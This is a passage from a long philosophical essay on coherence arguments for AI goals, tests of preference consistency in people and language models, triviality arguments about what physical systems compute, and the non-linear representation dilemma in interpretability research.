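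A commenter on Ngo's post suggested, as a compromise, treating two histories as the same outcome if no optimising process in our part of the universe, such as a person, a company or evolution, is likely to care about the difference. This would block the triviality objection. It keeps the book and the song, which people care about, but rules out the twitching robot's utility function, because nobody minds whether the robot twitches left-right-left or right-left-right. The proposal resembles Broome's, which distinguishes outcomes only where it is rational to care, but it replaces the question about rationality with a factual one about who cares. Ngo replied that coherence theorems add little to an argument based on facts about which goals to expect. It is hard to see what the theorems add once those facts have largely determined which preferences are allowed.

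### Tests that an agent can fail

Economists have long tested people's choices for consistency, and they avoid triviality by fixing the outcomes before they look at the choices. Their main tool is a theorem that Sydney Afriat published in 1967. It applies to a finite record of what a shopper bought at various prices, and it assumes that she always prefers more to less. If she bought one basket when she could have afforded another, she revealed that she likes the first at least as much, and that she strictly prefers it if the other was cheaper. The theorem implies that some utility function over baskets fits the record if and only if these revealed preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference.

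Suppose that in one week apples cost £1 and pears £2, and a shopper spends £4 on two pears when two apples would have cost £2. The next week the prices are reversed, and she spends £4 on two apples when two pears would have cost £2. Her first purchase reveals that she prefers two pears to two apples, and her second reveals the opposite. If more is better, no utility function over baskets can fit both purchases.

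The contradiction depends on both assumptions. If "two pears in the first week" is a different outcome from "two pears in the second", the contradiction disappears, as it did for the woman who traded fruit. If she needn't prefer more to less, a constant utility function fits everything she does. The theorem doesn't justify either assumption, but both are reasonable for groceries.

Real people do fail tests of consistency. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 budget choices each. The researchers scored each person by how much they had to shrink the budgets to remove every contradiction, with 1 for perfect consistency. The average score was 0.88, which means shrinking the budgets by about 12%. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on GPT-3.5, with choices about risk, delayed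 payments, sharing and food. The model was more consistent than human participants, but became less consistent when the researchers presented the prices in an unusual format.

However, a high score is weak evidence of goals. A short program that always spends half its budget on each of two goods would choose consistently, but few people would say it wants anything. The drop in score under a new format is more informative, because an agent that cared about the goods should want the same ones however the prices are written.

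Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested a much wider range of preferences in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world and asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of them, presenting each pair in both orders. They then fitted a statistical model that gives each state an average utility and a spread. The further apart two states' average utilities are, relative to their spreads, the more reliably the language model should choose the state with the higher average.

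Larger models fitted this description better. For the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. Random choice would make a quarter of them cycles, because two of the eight possible patterns of pairwise choice among three options are circular. The larger models also valued lotteries closer to the average value of their prizes. On open-ended questions, the largest models picked the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. These results could have come out otherwise, so they avoid Shah's objection, and they show that a model's answers have a structure that simple randomness wouldn't produce.

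It is less clear whether the answers express stable values. The fitted utilities implied, for example, that GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in the United States. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) revisited this comparison in *Randomness, Not Representation* and found that the model largely stopped favouring one nationality when it could say that it valued both equally. The treatment of option order raises a similar concern. A model that always picks the first option it reads will choose each outcome half the time across the two orders, which the statistical model represents as indifference. That may be a fair interpretation, but it treats possible evidence of inconsistency as an ordinary preference.

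Forced choices also conceal the kind of agent that the philosopher Elliott Thornley describes in a separate objection to coherence arguments. While Shah says that every behaviour fits some utility function, Thornley says that an agent can have preferences that fit none and still avoid exploitation. The usual arguments assume completeness, which means that an agent comparing two options either prefers one or is indifferent. Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still have none when a dollar comes with the egg. If she were indifferent, the extra dollar would make her prefer the egg, so she has a gap in her preferences instead. A trader might hope to move her from the egg with a dollar to the album, and then to the egg without the dollar. She can prevent this by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Thornley shows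 that, under some assumptions about her foresight, this rule never makes her act against her preferences. If he is right, money pumps give little reason to expect advanced AI to have complete preferences, even if everyone agrees on what the outcomes are.

A different test looks at mistakes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether capable AIs will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting erratically. They run a model many times on the same task and divide its error into bias, which is the same on every run, and variance, which differs between runs:

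incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

If the right answer is 10 and a model always outputs 12, its squared error is 4, all from bias, so its incoherence is 0. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about the models' attitudes to safety. In all of them, failures became more incoherent as the models reasoned or acted for longer. The effect of size varied, but in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. The paper concludes that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

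The measure can mislead because it gives the share of error that comes from variance, not the amount. A second model that says 9 half the time and 11 the other half has a squared error of only 1, but its incoherence is 100%. It is more accurate than the model that always says 12, and its higher incoherence should not reassure us. Bias here means a consistent departure from the correct answer, so a model that reliably pursues the intended goal adds nothing to it. The share of variance could rise simply because training removes consistent mistakes faster than random ones.

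Commenters on LessWrong, the forum where Shah's post also appeared, objected that the debate runs together different meanings of coherence. One of the paper's co-authors, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, had earlier surveyed people, who rated more intelligent entities as less coherent. He had asked both how well an entity fits a single fixed utility function and how far it undermines itself. A thermostat fits a single utility function better than Google does, because Google has many loosely related aims. But someone who keeps making and abandoning the same resolution is incoherent in a more damaging sense, because each effort cancels the last. Even that kind of incoherence needn't make an AI safe. One commenter pointed out that a sufficiently capable incoherent agent could overpower a more coherent rival, and might reasonably decide that making its own preferences coherent wasn't worth the effort.

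## Whether every physical system runs every computation

A utility function describes what an agent chooses, while the computation the agent runs is supposed to explain how it chooses. For example, two calculators can give the same answers by different methods, and someone would have to look inside to find out which method each one uses. But if every object runs every computation, both calculators use both methods, so there is no difference in method to find.

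### From a pail of water to a proof

Ian Hinckfuss described his pail of water example in a discussion in 1978, and William Lycan published it in 1981. The example depends on the water's motions happening to match a computation, but later versions of the argument are meant to work without that coincidence.

John Searle's version uses a brick wall. A computer contains electrical, thermal and vibrational activity, and we say that it runs a word processor because the electrical activity has the right structure. The wall contains more than 10²⁵ moving atoms, and Searle thinks that at least one pattern in their movement almost certainly has the same structure. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, notes that a sceptic could reasonably ask Searle to produce the pattern, or suspect that the argument works only for large objects. Hilary Putnam's 1988 proof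 answers both doubts by giving a recipe for finding the pattern in almost any object.

Putnam's proof concerns finite-state automata that take no input. Its main premise is that an ordinary object's total state, which includes every physical detail, never repeats exactly. A rock is an open system, so outside influences such as gravity and radiation constantly reach it. Some of these come from natural clocks, so they keep changing the rock slightly and prevent it from returning to an earlier state.

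Now watch a rock for four minutes. Call the set of all total states that it passes through in the first minute r1, the set for the second minute r2, and so on. These sets don't overlap, because no state recurs. We want to show that the rock implements a machine that alternates between two states, A and B. We let "r1 or r3" count as A and "r2 or r4" count as B, and the rock then goes through A, B, A, B. If we prefer a machine that cycles through three states, we only have to change the labels:

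| Minute | Rock's state | Two-state machine | Three-state machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r1 | A | A |
| 2 | r2 | B | B |
| 3 | r3 | A | C |
| 4 | r4 | B | A |

The argument depends on the premise that states never recur. If the rock had been in the same state during both of the first two minutes, that state would have needed both labels, A and B. Since every state is new, we can give it whatever label the machine requires. For a longer computation, we can watch the rock for longer or divide the time more finely.

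Sprevak points out that we often group physically different states together, as Putnam does when he counts "r1 or r3" as one state. A computer may store the same symbol as signals in different components, and a rock's atoms can have the same total thermal energy in countless arrangements. A critic who objects to Putnam's grouping therefore has to explain which groupings are acceptable.

Putnam also argued that being in state A causes the rock to move to state B, because someone with unlimited mathematical ability who knew the rock's state and every outside influence on it could calculate what it would do next. Chalmers replies that this gives the person too much information. The rock's present state is supposed to determine its next one, but Putnam also supplies every influence that reaches the rock during the next minute.

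Putnam conceded that the proof doesn't extend to every machine with inputs and outputs, since an object such as a wall can lack the required inputs. He claimed instead that any system with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton that shares them. Suppose one machine outputs zero whatever number it receives, and another checks whether the number is prime and then also outputs zero. If Putnam is right, anything that implements the first machine implements the second. The theory that minds are computations would then amount to behaviourism, the view that having a mind is behaving in certain ways.

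### Fixing the code before the run

Jack Copeland objected in 1996 that Putnam works in the wrong order, starting with the computation and then writing a code to fit it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view, in a genuine case we first identify the system's physical states and decide what each one stands for, then keep that code fixed while the computation generates further results.

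If we have to fix our labels for the rock after two minutes, we will have labelled r1 as A and r2 as B. In the third minute the rock enters r3, which by Putnam's own premise it has never entered before, so our code has no label for it. We can label it A only because we already know what the machine should do next. A calculator, by contrast, is useful because its code is complete before we press any keys, so we can read off the answer to a sum we haven't done.

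But it would be odd if what a system computes depended on when someone wrote the code. An engineer who takes apart an unfamiliar chip may work out its code years after it first ran, and the chip was surely computing all along. Copeland's defenders can answer that the engineer's code would have worked if she had known it earlier, and will work the next time the chip runs. But then the date doesn't matter, only whether the code covers cases that its author did not use to write it.

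In 2024, Anderson and Piccinini offered a test that doesn't mention timing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it requires every physical state with a given label to be exactly as informative about the course of the computation as the label itself. From the label A, we learn only that the machine is in state A. The rock fails the test because, if we know it is in r3, we also know that this is the second A of the run.

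### Transitions that never happened

Chalmers accepts Putnam's premise that the rock never repeats a state, but argues that implementation requires more than a matching sequence. First, the transitions have to be reliable. If slightly more or less sunlight had fallen on the rock in the second minute, it might have entered a state outside r2 that Putnam's code does not label. Second, the rock has to reflect all the machine's rules, including any the machine did not use in the single run that Putnam reproduces. If the machine also has states C and D, and would move from C to D, then the rock must have a state that counts as C, and would have to move to D if it were in C.

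Putnam had anticipated this kind of objection. He replied that claims about what would have happened depend on which imaginary situations we consider most similar to the actual one, and that similarity is vague. Chalmers answers that his condition requires the system to move from C to D in all, or perhaps most, situations in which it is in C, so it doesn't involve similarity. The law of gravity likewise applies to any two masses, not only those that happen to meet today.

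Many philosophers thought that this condition defeated the triviality argument, and Chalmers initially agreed. In the same 1996 paper, however, he proved that a rock can satisfy it with the help of two simple components. One is a clock, which reliably goes through a sequence of states whatever happens around it. The other is a dial, which has many possible settings and stays at whichever one it is given. To implement a machine that alternates between A and B if it starts in either, and between C and D if it starts in either of those, we can label the combined states as follows:

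| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | C | D |

Suppose the dial is at 1 throughout. The system reliably goes through A, B, A, B, because changes in the weather don't affect the clock. The system also satisfies the unused transitions. If the dial had been at 2 when the clock was at 1, the system would have been in C and then moved to D as the clock advanced. The table doesn't specify what follows the last column, but a clock that never runs out of new states removes that gap. A machine with more separate sequences only needs a dial with more settings.

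Anything with a clock and a dial therefore implements every inputless finite-state automaton. This requirement excludes very little. Chalmers suggests that radioactive decay might supply a clock and that marks on a rock can serve as a dial, and Sprevak notes that we could also put a wristwatch inside the object.

Chalmers attributes the result to the use of automata without inputs. Such a machine can only follow a single sequence of states until it enters a loop, which is too simple a structure to describe a mind. Inputs allow the sequence to branch, because the next state then depends on the input. A clock can't imitate this because it advances in the same way whatever the input.

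A record of past inputs can, however. Suppose a machine tracks whether it has received an even or odd number of 1s, and a box prints each input on a roll of paper. Both always output zero. We label the box's state "even" when the paper shows an even number of 1s, and "odd" otherwise. Whatever is on the paper, and whatever input comes next, the box moves to the state with the correct label. It therefore implements the machine, even though nothing in the box counts the 1s.

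By the same method, a device that always outputs zero implements the machine that tests for primes, provided that the device has a dial and a record of its inputs. Chalmers finds this "quite counterintuitive" but accepts that it follows from the definition. He adds that any two people who would behave identically in all circumstances implement the same automata, as long as each carries a dial and a video camera to record inputs. One could object that whoever labels the states has to do the counting or the search for factors. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* rejects triviality arguments on grounds of computational complexity, while Chalmers instead changed the kind of machine being implemented.

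### States with separate parts

In a finite-state automaton, a state is a single label with no internal structure. Chalmers replaced this model with the combinatorial state automaton, whose state is a list of values, one for each part of the machine. Its rules specify how each part's next value depends on the parts' current values and any inputs. To implement the machine, a physical system must have a separate region for each part, and the regions must influence one another as the rules require.

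Take a machine with two parts, X and Y, each of which is either 0 or 1. At each step, X takes the old value of Y, and Y takes the old value of X. We try to implement it with a rock that has a wristwatch at each end, reading X from the left watch and Y from the right one. Suppose one o'clock on the left watch stands for X = 0. If Y is 0, the next value of X should be 0, and if Y is 1, it should be 1. But the left watch moves on to two o'clock in either case, so two o'clock would have to stand for both 0 and 1. No choice of labels can solve this problem, because the left watch's next state would have to depend on the right watch, and the two watches run independently.

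The requirement of separate regions is essential here. Without it, we could define "X = 0" as a long list of states of the whole rock, and do the same for Y. Chalmers shows that any system that implements the corresponding automaton without parts would then implement the one with parts as well, so a clock and a dial would again be enough. (Researchers who recode a whole layer of a neural network before looking for an algorithm in it also give up this requirement, and they face a triviality proof of their own.)

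Given this requirement, Chalmers thinks that complex machines have few implementations. A machine complex enough to describe a brain would have a vast number of parts that depend on one another in specific ways, and Searle's wall almost certainly contains nothing similar. Searle is right that we can describe one system in several ways, because most systems implement more than one automaton and a single computer can run several programs at once. An observer can choose which description to use, but choosing a description doesn't make it true.

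Chalmers admits that his definition is imperfect in two respects. One is that it admits some systems it should exclude. Suppose that at every step, each part of a system copies down the complete contents of every part, together with the latest input. Each part then contains a full record of the system's history, so we can label it in Putnam's way without giving any state two labels. With three parts, the system triples in size at each step, and after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. It would soon outgrow the known universe. Chalmers therefore considers it harmless in practice, but he thinks a correct definition would exclude it. He suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, and leaves it to others to define that exactly.

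The definition also excludes some systems it should include. Many ordinary computers use virtual memory, which stores a value wherever there is space and keeps track of its current location. Since the value has no region of its own, a strict reading implies that these computers don't implement the programs they run. Chalmers suggests that such a computer might implement a more complicated machine, which also keeps track of the locations, and that a mathematical relation could connect this machine to the original program. Anyone who takes this route has to say which mathematical relations are acceptable, because allowing any relation would bring back the triviality problem.

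### A bucket that sells Coke

Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in 2009 that a more elaborate triviality argument still succeeds. His example is a machine that sells Coke for 15 cents and takes 5-cent and 10-cent coins. Schiller's *The Swapping Constraint* sets out the example in detail. The machine needs three states, for holding no money, 5 cents or 10 cents. For instance, if it holds 10 cents and receives another 10, it releases a Coke with 5 cents change and returns to the state for holding no money.

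Godfrey-Smith replaces the insides of the machine with a bucket of water. Each coin dropped in leaves the water in a new state, and the ripples disturb the air above in a distinctive way. We attach a device that sorts these disturbances into three groups, one for no sale, one for a Coke and one for a Coke with change. There are eight possible sequences of three coins, each with its own ripples, and we build the device to respond correctly to all of them.

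This bucket does better than Putnam's rock, because it gives the right result for coins that nobody actually inserts. If we group its states suitably, it also has the three internal states of the Coke machine. Yet the water doesn't seem to keep a running total the way a real machine does, and most of the processing appears to happen in the sorting device. Godfrey-Smith thinks one could similarly turn any sufficiently complex system into a behavioural duplicate of an intelligent agent by changing the layer that connects it to its surroundings.

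Schiller thinks the argument also extends to machines with parts. Chalmers told Godfrey-Smith that it underestimates his own requirement. Chalmers requires every physical state that stands for a value of one part to behave correctly in combination with every physical state that stands for a value of the other parts, including combinations that would never arise on their own. Godfrey-Smith considers this too strict because brains change with age, so a brain would have to work properly with one region as it was in childhood and the rest as it is in old age. His reply is persuasive for brains but less so for laptops, which usually work well when someone adds a new memory chip to old components.

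Godfrey-Smith's own remedy is to require that the states we group together be physically similar. This excludes both the rock and the bucket. Computational explanations are attractive partly because they ignore physical details, so silicon and brass cogs can run the same program. The restriction still allows this, since it compares states only within a single system. But it means we can't decide whether something computes without looking at what it is made of, and it requires us to say which similarities count.

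Schiller tries to answer that question without an arbitrary standard, by counting two physical states as the same computational state only if we could swap them without changing how the system is disposed to behave. A vending machine that holds 5 cents in the morning differs microscopically from the same machine holding 5 cents in the afternoon, but customers would notice no difference if we swapped the two states. If we swapped two states of the bucket that both stand for 5 cents, later coins would cause different ripples, and we would have to rebuild the sorting device.

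Sprevak raises a different objection to Chalmers's solution, targeting the claim that we can translate any other kind of computing machine into a combinatorial automaton, so that a definition for one kind covers them all. Sprevak agrees that a translation may reproduce a machine's inputs and outputs, but doubts that it preserves the machine's method. A Turing machine, for example, has a head that follows rules and a tape that holds data. In Chalmers's version, both become entries in one long list, and the distinction between control and data disappears. This is a serious problem for a theory meant to distinguish between methods. Sprevak also argues that Chalmers's account fails to block the triviality arguments even for the machines it does cover.

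Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, argues that even under the repaired theories, the laws of nature allow a single system to implement several complex automata at once. Chalmers had already accepted this and suggested that a computer running two suitable programs might have two minds. Implementing several automata does not make computation trivial, because the system still fails to implement countless others. But the question of which computation explains a system's behaviour may have more than one answer.

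There is also a question about simple computations. On Chalmers's account everything computes something, since every object implements at least a machine with one state. He is content with this, because a claim that a brain runs a particular complex program remains informative. But others want a definition on which a rock doesn't compute at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mechanistic account, on which only systems whose parts have the function of processing symbols according to rules compute anything. (These "symbols" need not mean anything; they are states that the system can tell apart.)

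The mechanistic account has the advantage of allowing for mistakes. If a broken calculator displays 5 for 2 + 2, a purely causal account implies that it has correctly computed some other function, much as Shah's utility function implies that a twitching robot never makes a wrong move. On the mechanistic account, the calculator has failed to perform its function. But defenders of this account must then explain what gives a part its function. If they say that a part has a function because someone interprets it as having one, a critic could interpret the wall in the same way.

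### Lerchner's mapmaker

Searle's deeper complaint is that the interpretation of an object as running a word processor comes from an observer and not from the physics. He thinks this would be true even if only a few objects could count as running one, so the complaint doesn't depend on the wall. *The Abstraction Fallacy* (Lerchner, 2026) develops a similar idea. Alexander Lerchner works at Google DeepMind, but PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026) reports that he is not speaking for the company.

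Lerchner argues that computation requires a "mapmaker", an agent with experiences who divides continuous physical processes into a finite set of symbols. He accepts that a transistor can settle at a stable voltage on its own, but argues that the voltage is a 1 only if someone assigns it that meaning. A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a physical change, but it makes no difference to the computation if the mapmaker treats both voltages as the same symbol.

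Lerchner's main example is a device that steps through a fixed sequence of voltages. Depending on the code used to read it, the sequence is a melody, the same melody played backwards, a series of share prices or noise. Lerchner concludes that the physics doesn't determine which computation takes place. He then infers that computation can't produce consciousness, because a conscious mapmaker must already exist for any computation to take place.

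The melody example shows that an observer has some freedom, but not how much. Consider a circuit that outputs a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. If "high" stands for 1, this is an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If "high" stands for 0, it is an OR gate, which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 0. Nothing in the wiring favours either description. But no renaming of the voltages can turn the circuit into an exclusive-or gate, which outputs 1 when its inputs differ. An exclusive-or gate gives each output for two of the four possible pairs of inputs, while this circuit gives one output for three pairs and the other for one. The observer can therefore choose between only a few descriptions. Some philosophers accept that context settles this remaining choice without concluding that every description is equally good.

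Chalmers can accommodate this freedom because he treats an automaton's states as positions in a structure, whatever we call them. Lerchner treats them as concepts in someone's mind, which makes computation require a mind by definition. Chalmers would reject that definition. He could agree that a calculator's display means "seven" only to people who can read it, and still hold that the calculator has a causal structure that a rock lacks. Similarly, if 2.0 and 2.1 volts are both below the next transistor's threshold, the transistor will stay off at either voltage, whether or not anyone has decided to treat them as the same.

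Like Lerchner, the philosopher Michael Kirchhoff doubts that physical systems literally compute. He argues that computational models can't be literally true of the systems they describe. Egan replies in *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute* that Kirchhoff's criticism of her account rests on a misunderstanding.

Responses to Lerchner are divided. *The Structural Conditions of the Mapmaker* (2026) accepts his argument in full, but says he underspecified what can be a mapmaker and adds three conditions. *Computation enables action exploding the simulation fallacy*, a post on LessWrong, objects that the mapmaker must be part of the brain. According to the post, we detect mapmakers in other people because those people can describe their perceptions in ways that fit our own and act with a purpose. If this is the right kind of evidence, a machine could in principle provide it too.

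One worry is that a brain would need a further mapmaker to interpret it. Lerchner replies that the mapmaker is the whole living organism, whose metabolism sorts its surroundings into distinct states without any inner reader. His reply avoids an endless series of interpreters, but it concedes that a physical process can do the sorting by itself. To deny that a computer's circuits can do the same, he has to rely on his further claim that only an experiencing organism can turn sorted states into symbols. Putnam's proof doesn't support that claim, because the proof concerns how freely we can label a system's states, not what kind of thing must do the labelling.

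## The proof that any neural network can be matched to any algorithm

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability face the problem of the two calculators. They can see what a neural network outputs, but they want to know which method it uses. A network passes its input through layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can read every activation, but the activations aren't labeled with what they represent. Researchers therefore propose a simple algorithm and test whether it is a causal abstraction of the network.

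### How the test works

A common example is the hierarchical equality task. The input consists of four short lists of numbers, x1 to x4, and the correct output is the truth value of

(x1 = x2) = (x3 = x4).

The answer is "true" if the items match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm compares the items in the left pair, compares those in the right pair, and checks whether the two results agree. A network might give the right answers without making these two comparisons separately.

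To find out, we take two inputs, a base and a source. We run the algorithm on the base input, but replace the result of its left comparison with the result from the source input:

| | Left pair equal? | Right pair equal? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base input | Yes | No | False |
| Source input | No | Yes | False |
| Base input with the source's left result | No | No | True |

If the network runs this algorithm, the same swap inside the network should make it output "true". It can't output "true" by copying its answer to either input, because both of those answers are "false".

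The hard part is finding where the network stores the left comparison, which may be spread over many neurons. Researchers use a translation map, an invertible function that recodes a layer's activations as an equally long list of new numbers. For a layer with two activations, *a* and *b*, the map might produce *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. If the network stores the comparison in the sum, we can then change the sum and leave the difference alone. In a layer with 16 activations, researchers might reserve eight of the 16 new numbers for the left comparison. The test then has four steps:

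1. Run the network on both inputs up to the chosen layer, and recode the activations.
2. Copy the reserved numbers from the source input into the base input's list.
3. Reverse the recoding and let the network finish its run.
4. Check whether the network's output matches the algorithm's.

The share of swaps for which the outputs match is the interchange intervention accuracy. On the equality task, guessing would score about 50%.

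Nobody knows the right translation map in advance, so researchers train one. They keep the network fixed and adjust the map until the network's outputs match the algorithm's on a large set of example swaps, then measure the map's accuracy on new swaps. In the original version of this method, the map could only rotate the list of activations, which mixes them in fixed proportions. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction, and the results are very different without it.

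### Why a perfect map always exists

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Denis Sutter, Julian Minder, Thomas Hofmann and Tiago Pimentel prove that any network can be perfectly matched to any algorithm under five conditions:

- We can number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on.
- No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would make the network produce it.
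- The network has room for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network already solves the task.

Because of the last condition, "any algorithm" means any algorithm that gives the same outputs as the network. The theorem implies that the test can't distinguish between different methods of adding, but it doesn't imply that a network that adds numbers can be matched to an algorithm that multiplies them. Putnam similarly claimed that a system implements every automaton that shares its inputs and outputs.

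The proof constructs the translation map. Suppose that the base input in the table is number 12 on our list of inputs and the source is number 47, that the layer has two neurons, and that the algorithm has one inner variable, the result of the left comparison. The map recodes the activations for input 12 as (12, 12) and those for input 47 as (47, 47). It can do this for every input because no two inputs produce the same activations. We reserve the first number for the left comparison. Although 47 is only a serial number, anyone with the list can look up input 47 and see that its left pair is unequal.

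The swap produces (47, 12). No single input produces this combination, so we can map it back to any activations that aren't already used. The left pair of input 47 and the right pair of input 12 are both unequal, so the algorithm would output "true", and we choose unused activations that make the network output "true" as well. Some are always available, because tiny changes to the activations don't change the output. Doing this for every possible pair of inputs makes the match perfect.

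The network must solve the task because the base and the source may be the same input. In that case, the swap replaces a value with itself, such as 12 with 12, and the network's output doesn't change, so the map can't correct a wrong answer. For algorithms with more steps, the proof repeats the construction layer by layer and uses the spare neurons to carry information forward.

In this construction, the network doesn't have to compare anything, because whoever builds the map makes the comparisons and stores the results in it. Similarly, the sorting device did most of the processing for Godfrey-Smith's bucket. The map is a contrived interpretation, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting. A rotation can't do the same, because a rotation of 16 numbers has only 120 adjustable angles, far too few to store a separate answer for each of a million swaps.

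### How realistic the conditions are

The first condition holds for language models, since we can list all possible texts in order of length. It fails for the equality task if the inputs can be any real numbers, but a computer can represent only finitely many of them.

Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, meet the second condition with probability one when their weights are random. Such transformers keep all inputs distinct, even though several of their components can give the same result for different inputs. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to trained models. For any two different prompts, the weights that would produce identical activations form a set with zero volume, like a line on a sheet of paper. Randomly chosen weights have zero probability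 of being in that set. Training doesn't change this, because training steps can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten it to zero volume.

They also looked for counterexamples among 100,000 prompts, which make about five billion pairs, and found no two with the same activations at the last token (a word or part of a word) in any model they tested. From the activations of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, they recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error. Someone could still deliberately make two prompts produce the same activations, for example by giving two tokens identical starting values. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that language models are not invertible for arbitrary inputs, only for the restricted set that they actually receive, which is the set the theorem concerns.

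The third condition can fail when a model has a large vocabulary and a narrow final layer, because there may be tokens it can never rank first. Sutter and colleagues cite Andreas Grivas and colleagues, who found that this rarely happens in practice. Large networks easily meet the fourth condition for most reasonable algorithms. The fifth requires the network to answer every input correctly, which few real networks do.

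The proof also assumes that activations have unlimited decimal places, so the map never runs out of unused ones. Real activations are less precise, but this hardly matters for a finite experiment. Sixteen 32-bit activations have about 10¹⁵⁴ possible combinations of values, far more than the number of swaps Sutter and colleagues used to train their maps, which was about a million.

### Matches with trained and untrained networks

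A map that exists in theory may be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of map: one that leaves the activations as they are, one that rotates them, and a non-linear one that is a small invertible neural network.

The first experiment used a network with three layers of 16 neurons that solved the equality task more than 99% of the time. With rotations, the algorithm that makes both comparisons matched the third layer much less well than the first, which could suggest that the network makes the comparisons early and then merges the results. With non-linear maps, the algorithm matched every layer almost perfectly, so there was no longer a difference between layers to support that conclusion.

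A related experiment gives stronger evidence, because Sutter and colleagues knew which algorithm they had trained the network to use. The task uses six lists of numbers, and the output is "true" if x3 = x4 and at least one of the other two pairs, x1 and x2 or x5 and x6, is also equal. The first algorithm checks whether the left and middle pairs are both equal, and whether the middle and right pairs are both equal, then checks whether either result is "true". The second checks the middle pair separately from the other two. The researchers trained a network to use the first algorithm in its second layer. With rotations, the first algorithm matched perfectly and the second scored only about 75%. With non-linear maps, the difference almost vanished, so the test failed to identify the algorithm the network had been trained to use. The same thing happened when they trained a network to use the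 second algorithm.

They also tested untrained networks with random weights. On the equality task, which an untrained network can't do at all, the best of five attempts with the most complex map reached an accuracy of over 80% in the first layer.

The results were even more striking for language models. In the indirect object identification task, a model reads text such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The algorithm records in one inner variable whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. If we replace this variable's value with the value from a sentence in which the first person named is the giver, the output should change to "Kristi".

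Sutter and colleagues used four models from Pythia, a family of open language models, with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task, but non-linear maps matched the algorithm almost perfectly to all four models before training. After full training, the two small models still couldn't do the task, and the maps still matched the algorithm to them, though less closely than before. The researchers suspect that late in training, the activations of small models bunch together in a way that makes information harder for the map to extract. If the accuracy of the match measured how far a model runs the algorithm, it would be strange for training to lower it.

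The theorem doesn't cover models that fail the task, but its proof suggests why they can still match the algorithm. The network has to produce the right answer by itself only when a swap changes nothing. Most test cases combine two different inputs, so the map can steer the network towards the desired answer.

The largest model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most complex map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, even before training. The accuracy of rotations rose roughly in line with the model's performance and came close to perfect only at the end. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to think that rotations reveal the real algorithm while non-linear maps create one, but they say they can't justify this formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so they too may add something that isn't in the model.

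### Where the matches fail

For one algorithm for the equality task, every map tested failed. This algorithm stores x1 itself, rather than the result of a comparison, and then computes the answer in a single step. The maps' accuracy stayed near 50% in all three layers, which is no better than guessing.

The theorem seems to imply that a perfect map exists here too, so Sutter and colleagues looked for the reason training had not found one. All 1,280,000 random inputs produced different activations, so the network had not lost the information. A non-linear map trained on 1,000 swaps scored over 99% on those same swaps. When trained on the full set of 1,280,000, it never exceeded 55%, even on the swaps it had trained on. The map was apparently large enough to memorise the answers for 1,000 swaps, but too small to memorise them for the full set.

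The activations suggest why this algorithm was harder to match than the others. In the third layer, the closest activations for inputs with the same results on both comparisons were about 0.0003 apart, while the closest for inputs with different results were about 0.015 apart. The network had almost erased the exact value of x1 but kept different comparison results clearly separate. The test's negative result was sensible here, because a map of limited size could use the comparison results but could not recover the nearly erased value of x1.

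The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on new inputs. In the main language model experiments, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences, and the results did not separate the trained model from the untrained one. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, they found no match for the untrained model with 410 million parameters. The trained model still matched perfectly with a non-linear map and fairly well with a rotation. This result is for one model on one task.

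A failed match can also mislead, because a low score may reflect a poor search rather than the absence of the algorithm. When the researchers repeated the experiment on five versions of this model, each trained from a different random start, they failed to match one that had learned the task. They think they probably trained the map badly.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A researcher who allows only rotations may miss information that the network stores in a more complicated way, but one who allows any map can match the network to almost any algorithm. Geiger and colleagues respond that no one has yet found a pretrained language model that stores one of an algorithm's variables non-linearly.

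The same problem came up in an earlier debate about probes. To find out whether a network represents, say, the grammatical number of a noun, researchers would train a second model, the probe, to predict it from the network's activations. A simple probe might miss the information, while a complex one might learn the task itself. Some researchers hoped to avoid this by intervening on the network instead of only reading from it. But a translation map also has to be trained, so researchers still have to decide how complex it can be.

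### Many explanations for one small network

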